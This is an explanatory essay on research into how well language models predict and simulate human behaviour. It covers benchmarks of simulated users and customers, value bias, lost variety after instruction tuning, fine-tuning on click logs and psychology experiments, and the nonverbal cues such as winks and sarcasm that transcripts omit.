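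The richest test of conduct alone uses data from Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with more than 400 million daily users. In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called OmniBehavior from the complete logs of 200 users between September and November 2025. The logs contain 2.12 million interactions, including watching and liking videos, searching, buying things and arguing with customer service. The researchers gave each model a user's profile, part of their history and a new situation, such as a particular video or product, and asked what the user did next.

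The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55 out of 100, and most of the others scored between 32 and 41. Three human annotators given the same kind of information scored only 56.11 on a sample of the tasks, so part of the models' shortfall must come from the difficulty of predicting what people do on a video app. Another Claude model graded the written replies, which may have raised Opus 4.5's overall score a little, but it did not grade the predictions of likes and purchases.

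The models consistently overestimated how active and how pleasant people are. Real users liked, shared or bought what they were shown less than 10 percent of the time, and models such as Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3 Flash overestimated this engagement by 40 to 60 percent. In conversations with customer service, real users often expressed strong negative emotions, while the users simulated by the models were mostly neutral or positive. The true difference is probably larger, because the researchers had removed interactions that a program flagged as harmful, such as hate speech.

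The simulated users were also too much alike. Chen and colleagues described each user by the rates of 19 actions, then compared the variation within each user's behaviour to the differences between users. Among real people, the variation within one user was only about 0.29 times the difference between users, so each person had recognisable habits. Among simulated users the ratio was between 0.7 and 0.87, which made them hard to tell apart. Chen and colleagues call the result a "positive average person".

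Predicting whether a particular woman in Chengdu will like a particular video requires information from her own log, and the models did use it. When the researchers removed the history from one Qwen model's prompt, its ability to rank what users would and wouldn't do fell from 0.67 to 0.52, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. With another user's history, it scored 0.49. But a user's history also shows how rarely she likes anything, and the models still predicted too many likes, so missing information can't fully explain the overestimate. Giving the models more history, up to 128,000 tokens, did not reliably help. Some researchers have instead fine-tuned models on such records.

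### Samples that drift towards the ideal

The errors about giving and about Kuaishou users both make people look better, or at least keener, than they are. One possible cause is value bias, in which a model's examples shift from what is common towards what is desirable. People have a similar tendency. In a 2020 study by Bear and colleagues, participants estimated the average amount of television watched at 3.38 hours a day and the ideal amount at 1.63. Other participants, asked for the first number that came to mind, gave a mean answer of 2.87, between the two.

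Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, adapted this experiment for GPT-4. For each of 40 topics, they asked three questions in separate conversations:

- What is the average amount? The answer is *C*ₐ, the average.
- What is the ideal amount? The answer is *C*ᵢ, the ideal.
- What is the first number that comes to mind? The answer is *C*ₛ, the sample.

Their measure of value bias, α (alpha), shows how far the sample has moved from the average in the direction of the ideal:

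α = (*C*ₐ − *C*ₛ) × sign(*C*ₐ − *C*ᵢ)

The sign is +1 when the average is above the ideal and −1 when it is below. This makes α positive whenever the sample is on the ideal's side of the average, whether the ideal is to do more of something or less. To compare topics with different units, the researchers divided by the distance between the average and the ideal:

α̂ = α / |*C*ₐ − *C*ᵢ|

On this scale, 0 means that the sample equals the average and 1 means that it equals the ideal.

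For the number of sugary drinks a person has in a week, for example, GPT-4 gave 6.53 as the average, 0 as the ideal and 5.7 as the sample. The average is above the ideal, so the sign is +1 and α is 6.53 − 5.7 = 0.83. Dividing by 6.53 gives an α̂ of about 0.13, which means the sample is about 13 percent of the way from the average to the ideal.

Of the 36 topics with usable answers, 24 had a positive α, which is more than chance would easily explain (p = .033), but the individual answers cast doubt on this result. GPT-4's samples were 3.7 for the number of calories a person eats in a day, 3.35 for the percentage of students who cheat in an exam, and 3.6 for the number of times a person checks their phone in a day. The model apparently answered many of the questions with a number near three. For most topics the ideal was lower than the average, often zero, so such an answer would often fall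 on the same side of the average as the ideal by accident. People in the 2020 study gave sensible samples, such as 1,859 calories.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Sivaprasad and colleagues invented a hobby called "glubbing", which GPT-4 could not have read about, and put 100 people's weekly hours into the prompt. The hours came from a bell curve with a mean of 45, and each had a grade beside it. In one version, the prompt described glubbing as healthy and gave the best grades to those who did the most. In another, less was better. The model reported an average close to the true one in both versions. But when asked for the first number that came to mind, its answers averaged 46.7 hours if more was better and 36.5 if less was better. Its answers did not shift significantly when the grades were random or left out.

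The model in this experiment had all the facts and could report the average correctly, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain the drift. However, the drift was much larger downwards than upwards, and a made-up hobby with school grades is very different from real conduct.

The same group repeated the work on a larger scale in *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025). They report that samples from 15 models leaned towards the ideal across 500 concepts. This tendency was stronger in larger models and in those with assistant training. They leave open whether the ideals come from the original training text, from people's ratings during assistant training, or from both.

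### Simulated customers who are too polite

The other main suspected cause is assistant training, which teaches a model to be patient, clear and cooperative. Those are the wrong qualities for playing a tired passenger whose flight has just been cancelled. This matters in practice because companies test customer-service agents on simulated customers before using them with real ones.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customers' requests to an airline or a shop. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulators played the customers, following the same instructions and dealing with the same agent. The table compares the people with GPT-4o.

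| Share of customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

A typical person began by asking for help with a return and gave the details when the agent asked. Simulators tended to give the name, email address and order number in the opening message. When something went wrong, people were more likely to get annoyed, while simulators were more likely to suggest another way politely. The simulators' behavior made the job easier for the agent, which succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 percent with the most helpful simulators.

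Zhou and colleagues combined six measures, covering behaviour, the agent's success rate and the ratings customers gave afterwards, into an index of how closely a simulator resembles people. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. These people were paid to play customers and had no real holiday at stake. Real customers may well be ruder, so the simulators could resemble them less closely than they resembled the participants.

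If simulators have learned how customers behave but don't show it, better instructions might help. Zhou and colleagues tested this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, using a prompt based on their findings about real customers. Some features of the model's behaviour moved closer to people's, which suggests that it could produce them when told to. But others moved away, and its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. In this test, describing how people behave wasn't enough to make the model behave like them, though one failed prompt doesn't show that the knowledge is missing.

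Specialised training had not solved the problem either. Developers had fine-tuned four of the simulators to imitate users or to behave more like people, and these scored between 46.9 and 67.2. The four models were small and had trouble following the instructions, so their scores are weak evidence against the approach. The study also does not establish that assistant training makes simulators polite, because the simulators differ in size, training text and much else. Isolating the effect of assistant training requires comparing the same model before and after it.

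### Describing a group and imitating its members

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) made that comparison for variety rather than politeness. They studied "silicon sampling", in which researchers tell a model to answer a survey as a series of invented people and then add up the answers. The method works only if the answers vary as much as real people's do.

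Language models often hardly vary their answers when asked to choose at random. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent of the time, and it chose A in all 200 trials. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78 percent of trials. GPT-4o correctly described the 70–30 distribution when asked to. That took little more than repeating the instruction, but it confirms that the model had not misread it.

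To find the source of the problem, Jang and colleagues used OLMo-2, whose developers have published a version from each stage of training. They measured the distance between the distribution they asked for and the one they got, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After the first stage, text prediction, the distance was 0.24. It rose to 0.32 after training on example conversations, 0.41 after training on preferences between answers, and 0.44 after training on tasks whose results can be checked automatically.

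More training of any kind might have had the same effect, so they also checked two descendants of another model, Qwen2.5. The original was off by 0.20. A version trained on trillions more tokens, but not trained to follow instructions, was off by 0.17, and the assistant version was off by 0.54. Assistant training therefore seems to cause much of the loss of variety, although the original models were not reliable either.

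A model that always gives the most likely answer exaggerates whatever most people do, good or bad. When most people behave well, the resulting lack of variety can be mistaken for virtue. In the hypothetical office whose staff wash 80 percent of their mugs, a model that knew this figure and always gave the most likely answer would simulate an office with no dirty mugs. If the staff washed only 40 percent, the same model would simulate an office where nobody ever washes up.

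This could help explain why the simulated Kuaishou users were so alike, but not why they gave so many likes. Real users ignore most of what they see, so a model that always chose the most likely response would predict too few likes, but these models predicted too many. Something else must have pushed their answers in the positive direction, possibly value bias or the habits of a helpful assistant.

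Jang and colleagues also measured how much accuracy a model loses by imitating people one at a time instead of describing them as a group. They took 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and had GPT-4o answer each as 100 different invented people. When they repeated a sample of these questions 50 times, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57 percent of the person-question pairs. The pooled answers were 0.46 away from the real survey results. When they instead asked the model once what percentage of the public would choose each answer, the distance fell to 0.22. The direct question was still more accurate when the invented people matched the demographic profiles of the actual respondents.

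More than half of the error in this case came from how the researchers elicited the model's answers, not from gaps in what it had learned. The remaining 0.22 may reflect missing knowledge. But surveys record what people say, and comparable figures for conduct are scarce. The dictator games give reason to doubt that predictions of conduct would improve as much. Capraro and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to describe a whole population's choices at once, and it still predicted that people would be more generous than they were.

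## What changes when a model is trained on recorded choices

Better questions correct only some of a model's errors about people, so researchers have also fine-tuned models on records of what people did. Unlike most diaries, gossip and court archives, these records often include the times people could have done something but didn't. For example, a website can count both the clicks on a headline and the times people saw it and scrolled past.

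Jung and An (2026) used a log of this kind to compare two versions of the same model in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*. They simply asked one version which headlines readers would click, and fine-tuned the other on clicks.

### The headline tests

The news site Upworthy used to test several headlines for the same story, showing each one to a random share of its audience. J. Nathan Matias and colleagues published the results in 2021 as the Upworthy Research Archive, which covers 32,487 experiments. For each headline, the archive lists how many times the site showed it and how many clicks it received.

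Jung and An compared only headlines that ran with the same story, image and opening paragraph. Each reader saw a randomly chosen headline, so any reliable difference in clicks must come from the wording. They left out about six months of tests from 2013 and early 2014 because the archive's creators later found a fault in the randomisation.

From each remaining experiment, they took the two headlines whose click rates differed most clearly, skipping experiments where chance could easily explain the difference. A model has to pick the headline that got more clicks, so guessing would be right half the time. They used experiments from before October 2014 for training and 2,892 pairs from later experiments for testing.

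One exam pair introduced a story about Batman. People clicked on "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree." 1.20 percent of the times it appeared, and on "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" 0.27 percent of the time.

### One model, asked and grounded

Both versions started from Qwen3-8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model, before it had any assistant training. Jung and An told the asked version that it was scrolling through a social media feed, showed it the two headlines and asked which it would click on. They asked each question with the headlines in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second option. The asked version chose the winner in 53.7 percent of pairs, barely better than chance.

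To ground the model, they kept its original parameters fixed and trained a small set of added ones, a technique called LoRA. In the version they used as their main benchmark, the model reads up to eight lettered headlines from one test and is asked which one readers clicked most. Training moves the probability the model gives each letter towards that headline's share of the click rates. For two headlines with the Batman pair's rates, the targets would be 82 and 18 percent. The trained model chose the winner in 86.5 percent of exam pairs.

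Jung and An also tried training on the raw counts. This is harder because a dull headline on a story about a rescued baby may get more clicks than a brilliant one on a story about zoning. They therefore split the predicted click rate *q* into two parts:

*q* = σ(*a* + *s*)

Here *s* is the model's score for the headline, and *a* is the article's appeal, which is the same for all its headlines. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) turns any number into a rate between 0 and 1. The model receives a single headline and the question of whether a reader would click it, and *s* is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability for "click" to its probability for "skip".

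If the site showed a headline *n* times and readers clicked it *c* times, the training procedure tries to maximise this sum over all headlines:

log-likelihood = Σ [*c* log *q* + (*n* − *c*) log(1 − *q*)]

The first term rewards a high predicted rate for every click, and the second rewards a low predicted rate for every time somebody scrolled past. At each step, the procedure finds the *a* that best fits each article's clicks, then adjusts the model's scores. For the Batman story, scores of 0.75 and −0.75 with an *a* of −5.16 would reproduce both click rates. A more popular story with the same contrast between its headlines would have a higher *a* but the same two scores, so a headline's score doesn't depend on how popular its story is.

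This version was right on 87.4 percent of pairs. Jung and An had planned in advance to test whether it would beat the version trained on click shares, but the difference of 0.9 points could easily be due to chance. A small difference isn't surprising, because the two methods are mathematically almost the same when click rates are as low as Upworthy's, around 1 percent.

| Method | Pairs right |
|---|---|
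| Qwen3-8B, asked | 53.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, asked | 62.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, asked after ten solved examples | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked | 72.1% |
| Simple classifier trained on the pairs | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, grounded in click counts | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, grounded in click shares | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, grounded in click counts | 87.4% |

The exam was easier than an editor's job because it included only clear differences, whereas a third of the later experiments had none. When choosing among all the headlines in a test, about four on average, the grounded 8B models picked the best one 46 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

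Upworthy's winning headlines may also have been in Qwen3-8B's original training data, since the site published them. But when Jung and An gave the model the first halves of 600 headlines, it completed only one exactly, and it recalled winning headlines no better than losing ones.

### Why asking fell short

Model size does not explain why asking failed. The grounded model with 0.6 billion parameters beat Claude Opus 5.5, a frontier model from Anthropic, by 11 points. More careful prompting helped a little. When Opus reasoned at length and took a majority of five votes, it reached 73.7 percent on a subset of 600 pairs. This only matched the simple classifier, which compares numerical summaries of the two headlines' meanings.

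Jung and An also trained a simple classifier on the numbers that Qwen3-8B computes internally when it processes a headline, without changing the model. This classifier was right on 81.3 percent of pairs, while one given only the probabilities of the model's answers was right on 56.1 percent. The model therefore already represented most of the differences in wording that matter for clicks, but its answers barely reflected them.

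The classifier had to learn from thousands of real results which differences matter and in which direction, so this doesn't mean that the model's original training had already taught it what readers click. That training seems to have supplied a detailed description of each headline, and the click data linked those descriptions to readers' responses. The amount of click data mattered too, since the model trained on click shares scored only 77.8 percent with a quarter of the training tests.

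### Headlines that ask questions

In the exam pairs, headlines with a question mark tended to lose to those without one. The correlation between having a question mark and winning was −.174. When Qwen3-8B was asked to choose, the correlation between the question mark and its choices was +.075, so it leaned towards the headlines that readers clicked less. Asking it instead which headline had got more clicks moved the correlation further from the readers', to +.101. Opus favoured headlines without question marks, as readers did, but too weakly, at −.072. A version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to pick winning headlines reached −.165 when asked exactly the same question as the original.

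Jung and An interpret the asked model's answers as reflecting stated preferences, but they surveyed no readers. Nobody knows whether Upworthy's audience would have said they liked question headlines. The model might have picked up the idea from articles about writing headlines, for example. Jung and An suggest asking a sample of readers about the same pairs, though such a survey could no longer reach the audience of 2013 to 2015.

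The result also does not show that question marks put readers off. Upworthy randomly assigned whole headlines, not punctuation, and a headline with a question mark usually differs from its rival in other ways. When Jung and An removed every pair with a question mark from one grounded model's training data, the model did just as well on exam pairs with question marks. Except for the main accuracy comparison, they did much of this analysis after seeing some results, so it needs repeating on other data.

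### Where grounding helped less

Outside headlines, grounding helped in some cases and not in others. Jung and An compared the grounded 8B model with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on three further kinds of behaviour. For news, the models had to pick which of up to five articles a reader clicked. For watch time, they had to pick which of two short videos a viewer watched to the end or for more than about 18 seconds. For likes, they had to say whether a short video was in the top or bottom quarter for likes per view. The extra information was the person's history for news and watch time, and a description of the video for likes.

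| Behaviour | Guessing | Sonnet, asked | 8B, grounded | Sonnet with extra information | 8B with extra information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News clicks | 22.1% | 28.7% | 31.0% | 38.1% | 40.2% |
| Watch time | 50% | 53.5% | 55.9% | 59.4% | 56.1% |
| Likes | 50% | 60.6% | 71.8% | 61.7% | 79.1% |

A list of the articles a reader had recently clicked helped both models about equally. On 3,000 new cases, they effectively tied, with the asked model getting 38.6 percent right and the grounded model 38.1 percent. A reading history is itself a record of behaviour, so an asked model that receives one is no longer working from text alone.

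For watch time, grounding had no clear advantage even without the history. The models saw only the videos' captions, which apparently contain little about whether somebody will keep watching. Adding the viewer's history helped Sonnet somewhat but hardly improved the grounded model. Jung and An attribute this to their training setup, which did not teach the model to use the history, so the result does not show that grounding cannot help.

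The benefit was clearest for likes. Another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, wrote a paragraph describing four still frames from each video, without judging their appeal. Adding this description raised the grounded model's accuracy by 7.3 points but left Sonnet's almost unchanged. On 200 new videos, the grounded model with descriptions scored 78 percent and Sonnet scored 58 percent. A description of the video seems to help only a model that has learned what viewers tend to like.

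Video length may explain part of the success with likes. A formula that used only video length was right 68.6 percent of the time, close to the grounded model's 71.8 percent without descriptions. When Jung and An matched the videos for length, however, the grounded model beat this formula by 15 points. A recommendation system had also determined who saw these videos, as with the news articles, so a model trained on such logs learns partly what the system showed people as well as what they like.

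### Choices in psychology experiments

A headline log records one kind of choice by an anonymous crowd. Psychologists have recorded many other kinds in the laboratory, where they also know what each participant had seen and done before. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on 160 of these experiments rewritten as plain text. The dataset, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. In a typical task, a participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and learns from the winnings which one pays better.

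The resulting model, Centaur, was trained with the same loss as ordinary text prediction, but the loss counted only the words that recorded a participant's choice. It therefore learned to predict what people chose rather than how experimenters write instructions.

Binz and colleagues held out a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur's average loss on their choices was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama before fine-tuning and 0.56 for the mathematical models psychologists had built for particular tasks. Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64 percent to the choice a person made, compared with about 56 percent for Llama and 57 percent for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

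Centaur also did better than Llama on tasks that differed from its training data. Psych-101 includes a game about spaceships searching for treasure, and Centaur could predict choices in a version about magic carpets. It improved on Llama even in logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data.

### What Centaur's critics found

Critics have mostly questioned what Centaur's accuracy shows. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) found that Centaur beat the specialised models even without a description of the task, but did worse than them on some tasks when it could not see a participant's earlier choices. Xie and Zhu argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of choices. For example, a person who has pressed J three times may be likely to press it again, regardless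 of what J stands for in the task.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions for four tasks with an instruction to always choose J. Centaur did not follow this instruction and still predicted the participants' choices better than the specialised models did. Given only the sequence of past choices, it outperformed the specialised models on two of the four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions, but it was more accurate with the original ones, so it must have made some use of them.

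The test with the misleading instruction to always choose J is less convincing than it seems. The text still showed that the participant did not always choose J, so ignoring the instruction was the right way to predict the next choice. The test without any task information is stronger evidence that Centaur relies on habits of response.

Whether that is a fault depends on what the model is for. People repeat themselves, and a forecaster should use that. But this skill requires a record of the person's earlier choices and won't help predict how someone will act in a new situation. Musslick (2025) makes a related distinction between predicting a participant's next response and generating a whole series of plausible responses from scratch. Binz and colleagues tested generation, the harder of the two, in three tasks, and Centaur's own choices resembled people's. In the slot-machine task, for example,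 its average score was 54.1 and people's was 52.8.

Other critics object to the idea that Centaur explains human thought. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) praises the dataset but argues that the model lacks basic human limits and behaves implausibly when experimenters change the conditions. The psychologist Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times were unlike people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) finds Centaur's accuracy unsurprising, since such models are good at finding patterns in large datasets, but sees practical uses for its predictions in areas such as medicine and disaster response. These objections matter a great deal to psychologists seeking a theory of the mind, but less for the say-do gap, where even a forecast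 without an explanation would help correct what people say.

### Following the same person

Psych-101 does not link the same participants across different experiments. Centaur could therefore learn how people in general behave in each task, but not whether someone who gambles in one task is generous in another. For *Cross-Centaur* (2026), Asano, Suganuma and colleagues had 601 people complete up to six tasks each, from a set of twelve on learning, risk, categories and social interaction. They then trained an eight-billion-parameter model to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another.

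To check whether the model was using information about the individual, the researchers also gave it another participant's record, or none. In tasks about risk and delay, it typically assigned a probability of 45 percent to a person's actual choice when given that person's own record, 42 percent when given another participant's, and 41 percent when given none. The effect is real but small, and it almost disappeared in the tasks about categories.

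The gains were smaller still for tasks that the model had not trained on. Asano and colleagues compared the model with an eight-billion-parameter version of Centaur that they had trained themselves, and the model did better on nine of the twelve unseen tasks, mostly by tiny margins. In one slot-machine task, the model's simulated players varied less than real ones, much as the simulated Kuaishou users did, so fine-tuning on behaviour does not automatically restore the differences between people.

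### When the recorded behaviour is an answer

Another successor, Chiron, is based on a broader definition of behaviour, which makes it less useful for comparing what people say with what they do. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026), Ye, Huo and colleagues fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model on questionnaires, personal writing and the published results of social science experiments. Given part of a person's record, Chiron predicted the missing answers correctly 50.4 percent of the time on average, compared with 39.3 to 41.8 percent for three frontier models.

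Most of these missing items are questionnaire answers, such as how justifiable a person thinks it is to cheat on taxes. A correct prediction matches the norm the person would state, but doesn't show whether that person cheats. Chiron also estimates personality traits from people's writing, but Ye and colleagues check these estimates against the same people's descriptions of themselves.

The simulations of whole experiments better show how models tend to make people too alike. Researchers often measure an experiment's effect by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the spread within the groups. If simulated participants barely vary, the spread shrinks and the effect looks far too large. On 15 experiments kept out of training, the frontier models' estimates of this measure were off by an average of 1.25 to 3.90, while Chiron's were off by 0.22.

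Ye and colleagues rarely had access to individual participants' answers, so they trained Chiron on invented participants whose averages and spread matched the published results. The model Chiron started from was off by 0.80, less than any frontier model. This fits Jang and colleagues' finding that assistant training reduces variety, although the models also differ in other ways.

### Learning from an audience's reactions

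Developers of ordinary language models often throw away records of behaviour. *Large Content and Behavior Models to Understand, Simulate, and Optimize Content* (Khandelwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a collection of emails from the energy company Enron. A model trained on it can learn how people write emails, but not whether anyone opened them. Collections of forum posts also often omit the number of likes and shares.

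They put such reactions back by writing them out as text. For example, the description of a YouTube video gave each scene's spoken words, a caption of its picture, and a number from 0 to 100 for how often viewers replayed it. They then trained a model with 13 billion parameters to fill in missing replay values, and counted an answer as correct if it was within 5 points of the actual value.

When only a few scattered values were missing, the model's best score was 64.8 percent, against 38.1 percent for GPT-4. When all the values were missing, the model scored 17.2 percent and GPT-4 scored 14.3 percent, while guessing would score 10 percent. The model could predict little from the content alone about which moments people would watch again, so most of its success depended on knowing how often viewers had replayed the other scenes, much as Centaur's depended on earlier choices.

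Reactions can also teach a model about the content itself. In *Teaching Human Behavior Improves Content Understanding Abilities of VLMs*, Singh, Harini S I and colleagues (2025) collected 730,000 images and videos from Reddit and YouTube and trained a vision-language model to predict viewers' comments and likes, and how often they replayed each scene. The model then improved across 46 tasks, such as recognising emotions and answering questions about videos. A second copy, trained on the same images and videos without the reactions, did about as well as the original model, so the extra images and videos alone can't account for the improvement.

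However, comments contain descriptions as well as recording behaviour. A viewer who writes that the ending made her smile describes both the video and her own response, and captions seldom mention either. Part of the gain may come from this extra description rather than from the model learning how people act. The comments are also selective, because most viewers never comment and Singh and colleagues kept the most popular comments.

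### What a click does not show

A click shows that somebody acted, but not why. The first Batman headline may have won because it did not name the superhero, because it sounded like a friend talking, or because readers wanted to argue with it. The archive cannot show which explanation is right. It also has no information about individual readers, so a model trained on it can describe how an audience responded but not what any one person would do.

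A click also doesn't show whether the reader was glad of it afterwards. People can dislike click-bait and still click on it, and in 2014 Facebook changed how it ranked posts to make such headlines less prominent. In the training data, a click that somebody regretted after two seconds counts as much as one that led to an absorbing article. Jung and An acknowledge that their model predicts clicks rather than any benefit to readers, and that a publisher could use it to write better click-bait.

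Longer attention is not a much better sign of approval. A video may play to the end because the viewer is delighted, because they are appalled, or because they ​have put the phone down. If a man says he can't stand celebrity gossip but reads it every evening, the log contains only the reading. A model trained on the log would correctly predict that he will read more, but it could not learn that he disapproves unless it was also trained on what he says.

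## Winks and other signals that a transcript omits

A transcript has the opposite problem to a log of clicks, because it records people's words but omits the looks and tones of voice that can qualify or reverse them. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle came up with the best-known example, a wink, and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz made it famous.

### Twitches, winks and parodies

Geertz (1973), in *The Interpretation of Cultures*, retells Ryle's story of two boys who rapidly close their right eyes. One has an involuntary twitch, while the other is winking at a friend as part of a conspiracy. A third boy thinks the wink was clumsy and closes his own right eye to parody it for his friends. If he doubts his talent for mimicry, he may first practise in front of a mirror. The original winker may have been faking, to make bystanders believe in a plot that didn't exist.

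All these boys make the same movement. According to Geertz, the one who winks is communicating, and doing so in a special way:

1. deliberately
2. to someone in particular
3. to convey a particular message
4. according to a code that his society shares
5. without the rest of the company knowing

The twitch has none of these features. The parody is deliberate and relies on the same code, but its message is ridicule, and it fails if the audience thinks the boy is really winking. Geertz adds that for the winker, closing his eye and winking are a single act, because closing one eye on purpose as a signal is winking where such a code exists.

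A thin description gives only the movement, "rapidly contracting his right eyelids", so it fits every boy in the story. A thick description includes the act's meaning and context, such as that a boy is practising an imitation of a friend's fake wink. Geertz calls the difference between a twitch and a wink "unphotographable", since none of the five features of a wink is a property of the eyelid.

That is true of a close-up of the eye. A longer and wider shot would contain more evidence, such as the mirror, the friend the winker was looking at, or an eye that went on twitching all afternoon. But viewers would still need to know the code, which they can't learn from a film of a single wink. A list of what each eyelid movement means wouldn't be enough either. Geertz thought Ryle's phrase "established codes" made interpretation sound too much like a cipher clerk's work, when it is closer to literary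 criticism.

A transcript of the boys' conversation omits the wink, so its reader doesn't know there was anything to interpret. A camera records the movement but not what makes it a wink, which viewers must infer from the surroundings and their knowledge of how people behave.

### One sentence, with and without a wink

Suppose some colleagues are complaining about people who invent dentist appointments to get out of meetings, and Anna says, "I would never do that." She may be serious, or she may be jokingly admitting that she does it all the time. The invented numbers below illustrate how much a wink can change the interpretation of her words.

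Before looking at Anna's face, a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that she is joking, which is odds of 1 to 4. If she is joking, she closes one eye 40 percent of the time, since many jokers keep a straight face. If she is serious, one eye closes 2 percent of the time, because of dust or a twitch. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

odds after = odds before × *P*(eye closes | joking) / *P*(eye closes | serious)

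Seeing the eye close multiplies the odds by 40/2, or 20, raising them from 1:4 to 5:1, a probability of 83 percent. If the listener is watching and the eye stays open, the multiplier is 60/98, and the probability falls from 20 percent to 13 percent.

Someone reading the transcript has to keep their estimate at 20 percent. Over many such remarks, this estimate would be right on average, but far too low whenever Anna winked and somewhat too high whenever she didn't.

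Someone watching a silent video sees Anna's eye close but doesn't know what she said. Even a viewer certain it was a wink couldn't tell whether it reversed "I would never do that" or "I always do that". The viewer could infer that Anna was probably sharing a joke with somebody, but nothing about dentists.

Context can raise or lower the estimate. If Ben spent Anna's last "dentist appointment" in the pub with her, he might start at 60 percent and end at 97. But if he knows that hay fever has made her eyes twitch all day, he learns much less from the movement. Suppose one eye closes 30 percent of the time when she is serious and 60 percent when she is joking. The multiplier is then only 2, and a listener who started at 20 percent ends at 33.

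| What the observer has | Chance that Anna is joking |
|---|---|
| Transcript | 20% |
| Words, and sight of her eyes staying open | 13% |
| Words, and sight of one eye closing | 83% |
| The same, plus knowledge of the pub | 97% |
| The same, plus knowledge of the hay fever | 33% |
| Silent video of one eye closing | Cannot judge, without the sentence |

A short clip with sound would be identical in the pub and hay fever cases. What separates them happened earlier, somewhere else.

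### Stress, glances and pauses

People also qualify what they say by stressing particular words. If Anna stresses "I" in "I would never do that", she hints that somebody else would, while stressing "that" hints that she might do something almost as bad.

The words of a sentence give some clues about where the stress will fall, and *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) measured how well models can predict emphasis from text alone. Text models of very different sizes, up to 30 billion parameters, all levelled off at about the same accuracy when sorting words into three classes of emphasis, with the best right 68.8 percent of the time. Models that processed the recorded speech did 16.5 points better on the same words. When two people read the same text aloud, a speech model's predictions matched the emphasis of the reader in the recording it was given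 far more often than that of the other reader. A larger text model would probably not close this gap, because a speaker can choose between different ways of stressing the same sentence.

Glances often show who a remark is for. "Somebody should apologise" is an accusation against whoever the speaker is looking at, but in a transcript it could be about anyone at the table. Video helps only if the viewer can follow the speaker's eyes, and *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (2025) found that models confuse where a head is pointing with where the eyes are looking. This mistake matters especially for winks, because someone hiding a signal from the boss may keep facing the boss while glancing at a friend.

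A transcript can lose hesitation just as easily. A guest who takes three seconds to answer "yes" when asked if he liked the soup probably didn't like it, but a tidy transcript will contain only the "yes". "Great idea" reads as praise if the reader can't see the speaker roll their eyes.

### Sarcasm from words, voice and face

Sarcasm is the best-studied case of people saying the opposite of what they mean. *MuSaG* (Scott, Züfle and Niehues, 2025) uses 214 short remarks from four satirical German television shows. Three people watched each remark with sound and decided whether it was sarcastic. Others judged it from the transcript, the sound or the silent video alone.

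The table covers the 155 remarks on which all three viewers agreed. It gives F1 scores, which penalise both missed sarcasm and false alarms. Guessing would score about 49. For each kind of input, the table shows the model that did best on the full collection.

| Input | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 86.1 | 87.8 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Sound | 87.9 | 66.8 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Silent video | 68.6 | 59.1 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
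| Sound and video | 100, by definition | 79.6 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

People score 100 on the last row only because their judgements with sound and video served as the right answers. Scott and colleagues conclude that people rely mainly on sound, but a recording contains the words as well as the voice. Hearing the voice improved people's scores by less than two points over reading the words. Satirists write their lines so the audience will get the joke, and the 155 remarks were the clearest ones, so the words probably revealed more than they would in ordinary conversation.

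Gemini scored 81.7 on the full collection with only the transcript and 67.0 with only the sound, although the recording contained the same words. Combining the two raised its score to 86.9, but adding the picture as well lowered it to 83.4.

*Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* (2025) describes a similar test of another model, Qwen2.5-Omni. When sound was added to the transcript, the model caught 34 sarcastic remarks it had missed in one collection and 23 in another. But its overall score on the first collection fell, so it must also have made new mistakes. *Spoken in Jest, Detected in Earnest* (2025), a review of research on sarcasm recognition, however, reports that systems combining words, voice and face consistently beat those using only one.

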